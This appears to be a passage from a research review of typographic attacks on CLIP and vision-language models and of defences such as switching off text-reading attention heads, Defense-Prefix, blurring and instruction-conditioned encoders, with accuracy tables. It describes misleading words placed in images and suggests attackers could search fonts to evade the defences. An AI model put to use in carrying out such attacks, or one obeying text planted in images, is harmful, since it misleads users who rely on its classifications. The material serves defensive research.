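| Model | Heads switched off | ImageNet-100 with wrong words | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Reading words |
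|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.94 → 66.84 | 74.36 → 75.00 | 55.53 → 25.03 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.90 → 72.22 | 79.76 → 79.52 | 65.77 → 35.50 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.08 → 75.34 | 83.74 → 83.40 | 63.50 → 51.27 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.70 → 68.76 | 83.24 → 82.58 | 65.10 → 51.40 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.90 → 78.64 | 85.06 → 84.72 | 74.84 → 54.47 |

The defence raised accuracy under attack by as much as 22.06 points, for ViT-G, and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than a point in every model. ViT-L lost slightly more on two other sets of ordinary photographs, 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food.

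### The same heads for print and handwriting

The printed words were all in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial, but the defence also worked against handwriting. It raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on two sets of photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes. Handwritten words evidently reach the class token largely through the same heads as printed ones. This fits the normalisation view, although the heads could be transmitting the appearance of the letters as well as the word.

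Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that such heads respond to the form of writing whether or not it is readable. They scored each head by how much the image patches with text contribute to its output. Scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H (0.79). Switching off the highest-scoring heads raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.7% on images with misleading words in seven styles, including neon signs, engraved metal plates and comic speech balloons.

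In ViT-B, some of these heads may respond to more than text. Liu and colleagues also scored the model's heads on blank borders, and these scores predicted which heads mattered about as well as the text scores did (a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.57). In ViT-H, scores from borders and other shapes without text were much worse predictors.

### Why switching heads off is better evidence than a probe

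The probes showed that the class token contains the printed word, but not that CLIP uses it. Switching off a head leaves the image, the captions and every other head the same, so if the classification then returns from the written word to the object, that head helped cause the error.

The procedure zeroes a head only if doing so improves accuracy under attack, so some gain on the images used for selection is guaranteed. The gains on the sticky-note photographs are more convincing because those images were not used for selection. If zeroing heads disturbed the model more generally, ordinary accuracy should have fallen.

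Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the chosen heads by degrees. They set the class token's weight on itself to a value *c* and rescaled the weights on the patches to add up to 1 − *c*:

*αⱼ*′ = (1 − *c*) *αⱼ* / Σₖ *αₖ*

At *c* = 1, the heads use no information from the patches. Attacks became less effective as *c* rose and more effective as it fell.

One head in ViT-B similarly puts more weight on the patches when the image contains text, without any intervention. This weight is higher for a random photograph with a printed word than for a random ordinary one 88.7% of the time. Many of the ordinary photographs with high weights contained watermarks or copyright tags.

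### A test on skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They added misleading labels to four sets of images, and chose the heads to switch off using one of them, ISIC2019, where the model decides whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Accuracy in per cent:

| Test set | Ordinary images | Misleading text | Misleading text, heads off | Ordinary images, heads off |
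|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80 | 55.19 | 70.92 | 77.47 |
| Melanoma | 84.10 | 62.10 | 81.40 | 84.40 |
| BCN20k | 31.99 | 19.65 | 26.46 | 32.49 |
| HAM10k | 35.66 | 19.48 | 24.42 | 40.20 |

The defence recovered 19.3 of the 22 points lost on the Melanoma set, but less than a third of the loss on HAM10k, which has seven diagnostic categories. BCN20k and HAM10k are also weak tests of whether the defence carries over to new images, because ISIC2019 draws on both collections.

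Text can be useful in medical images. Hufe and colleagues note that X-rays often carry printed markers such as "R", which normally indicates the patient's right side. A model that can no longer read text might miss such a marker.

### What the model loses

ViT-B lost more than half of its accuracy on the reading test, and ViT-H lost about a fifth. Materzyńska and colleagues' projection removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to read. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading, which rules out scanned documents and road signs.

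ViT-H gained more robustness to typographic attacks than ViT-B and lost far less of its reading ability, so robustness and reading may be easier to separate in some models than in others.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue that such attacks aren't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. But an attacker can try many words, colours and fonts and keep whatever works, much as Burbano and colleagues adjusted their signs. An obvious first choice would be lettering unlike the three fonts used to choose the heads.

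The method also protects only the class token, but many VLMs pass the patch vectors to the language model. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore zeroed the output of text-reading heads for every patch in the encoders of seven VLMs. On questions about photographs with misleading text, average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70.11% to 71.69%. These gains are far smaller than those in CLIP, although the paper's abstract describes them as substantial.

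One possible reason is that many of these encoders have no class token. Liu and colleagues instead chose the heads by their effect on the first visual token, assuming that it collects information about the whole image. If it doesn't, they may have switched off the wrong heads. A defence could also act later, inside the language model. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) examined five VLMs and found that the signal from text in images is concentrated there in very few directions, one of which accounts for 72.9% of its variation. Removing those directions would presumably also remove much of the VLM's ability to read text in images.

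### Comparison with a trained defence

Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, leaves the image encoder alone and trains one extra vector that goes into every caption. Hufe and colleagues compared it with their own method on ViT-L. Accuracy in per cent:

| Test set | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (attack) | 54.40 | 62.20 | 71.00 |
| Disentangling (attack) | 50.56 | 82.78 | 60.56 |
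| PAINT (attack) | 61.81 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| ImageNet-100 (ordinary) | 79.76 | 81.70 | 79.52 |
| Food-101 (ordinary) | 90.48 | 89.83 | 89.31 |
| Aircraft (ordinary) | 36.36 | 32.94 | 34.62 |

Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three attack sets, but on one of them, PAINT, it classified only five more of the 110 photographs correctly. On the third set, Disentangling, Defense-Prefix classified 40 more of the 180 photographs correctly. Neither method is clearly better overall. On ViT-L, the search for heads took about as long as training the prefix, roughly six and a half hours, but it was much faster on ViT-B.

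The two methods differ more in their side effects. Defense-Prefix doesn't change the image vector, so the model can still read text in images when the user leaves the prefix out, but the method does not protect a VLM that uses only the image encoder.

In their later paper, Liu and colleagues reduced the cost of head suppression on ordinary images by switching off a head only when its output is unusually strong. They first measured each head's average output *μ* and standard deviation *σ* on images without text. The head goes off when its output *φ* on a new image satisfies

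(*φ* − *μ*) / *σ* > *θ*

for a threshold *θ*. In one version of their method, this reduced the average loss on ordinary photographs from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the attack sets also fell by a few points. It is unlikely to help with reading, because the heads switch off on exactly the images that contain text.

### Removing text before the model sees it

A simpler defence is to edit the image. Hufe and colleagues used a program to detect text and blurred every region it found. Blurring beat Dyslexify on ImageNet-100 images with added words for all five models, by 1.7 points for ViT-B and 10.8 for ViT-G. Ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Combining the defences brought almost no further improvement.

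The detector has to run on every image. It also had an advantage in the test because all the words were in three ordinary printed fonts, and text detectors may miss unusual lettering that CLIP can still read. Blurring removes the text completely, so, like switching off heads, it is unsuitable for documents.

Transcribing the text before blurring it in the image would avoid that loss. A program would pass the transcript to the language model as typed text, marked as writing found in the scene. Hufe and colleagues' experiment covers only the blurring, so it doesn't show how well a model would use the transcript. The language model would receive the same input for every font if the program read them all correctly, but the transcript would lose formatting such as bold type.

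Converting text in an image to a transcript wouldn't necessarily make harmful text safer. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o complied with far more harmful requests when they were typed than when they were shown as images. A transcript might therefore make a model more likely to obey a written instruction, unless the label leads the model to ignore it.

### Telling the encoder what to look for

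All of these defences suppress text whether or not the user needs it. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, built an encoder called LIVE that takes an instruction along with the image. A text encoder turns the instruction into a vector, which enters the vision transformer with the image patches and can influence how it processes them.

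LIVE was trained on about 16.4 million examples, made from questions and answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about ImageNet photographs. Training brought the image vector close to the vector for the right answer, so the same photograph should give different vectors for different questions. In one example from the paper, an apple has a label that reads "iPod", and LIVE's attention concentrates on the label when the instruction is about the text and on the apple when it is about the fruit.

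LIVE helped against attacks much less than this example suggests. Mao and colleagues put a sticker with a wrong category name in the middle of ImageNet photographs. The original encoder, SigLIP 2, classified 48.31% of them correctly, and LIVE classified 51.48% correctly with the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" The improvement was far larger when the task was to name the written word instead, with accuracy rising from 10.48% to 38.99%.

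The comparison changes both the encoder and the instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the 3-point gain comes from the instruction to ignore the text. Testing LIVE on the same images with a neutral instruction would show this. Mao and colleagues also say that their method may handle negation poorly, which could affect an instruction to ignore something. An instruction that names what to look for, as in the apple example, might work better.

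LIVE also loses accuracy on ordinary classification. One version scored only 49.32% on ImageNet photographs without an instruction, and 68.18% with the best instruction found, "Classify the main object."

The questions were divided into four groups, and one group was left out of training each time to test how the model handled unfamiliar instructions. Training on all four groups gave an accuracy of 86.93%.

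| Group left out of training | Accuracy on that group |
|---|---|
| Fundamental properties | 74.05% |
| Spatial and textual questions | 82.48% |
| Viewpoint and composition | 83.40% |
| Dynamic events and inference | 83.28% |

The scores for three groups are 3.5 to 4.5 points below the full model's, not the 1 to 2 points that the paper's appendix gives. The full model's score covers all the groups together, so some of each difference may reflect how hard that group is. LIVE seems to handle many new kinds of question fairly well, but these were ordinary questions about photographs, so the results don't show whether it would follow an unfamiliar instruction to ignore text during an attack.

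### Whether better reading makes models easier to mislead

Training a model to read every font well might also make it follow misleading text in every font. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model on more fonts and then attacked it in those fonts. The evidence is strongest for encoders used alone. CLIP-type models that hardly read are almost immune to typographic attacks, and Dyslexify made models more robust by making them read less. If handwriting and print reach the class token through the same attention heads, a CLIP model that learned to read a difficult script would probably become vulnerable to attacks in that script too.

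The link between reading text and being misled by it is less clear in complete VLMs, which can apparently learn to read a word without treating it as the answer. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models made VLMs less vulnerable and better at understanding text. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that smaller models were good at repeating instructions written in an image but were less likely to be misled by them. LIVE improved at reading text and, slightly, at resisting it.

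Some training could affect both how models reason about text in images and how they respond to harmful requests in images. Sun and colleagues' self-distillation taught models to reason about pictured problems much as they do about typed ones. If it also made models respond to harmful requests in images as they do to typed ones, GPT-4o's low compliance with pictured requests suggests that some models would become less safe. Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

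A direct test would be to fine-tune a VLM to transcribe fonts it reads badly, and attack it in those fonts before and after training. The model would also have to transcribe each attack image, so that researchers could measure separately how often it reads the misleading word and how often it follows the word once it has read it. If only the first rate rose, attacks would succeed more often because the model could read more of the text. A second version of the training could include examples in which the correct answer requires ignoring the text, to test whether the model can learn to read the fonts without becoming more vulnerable.
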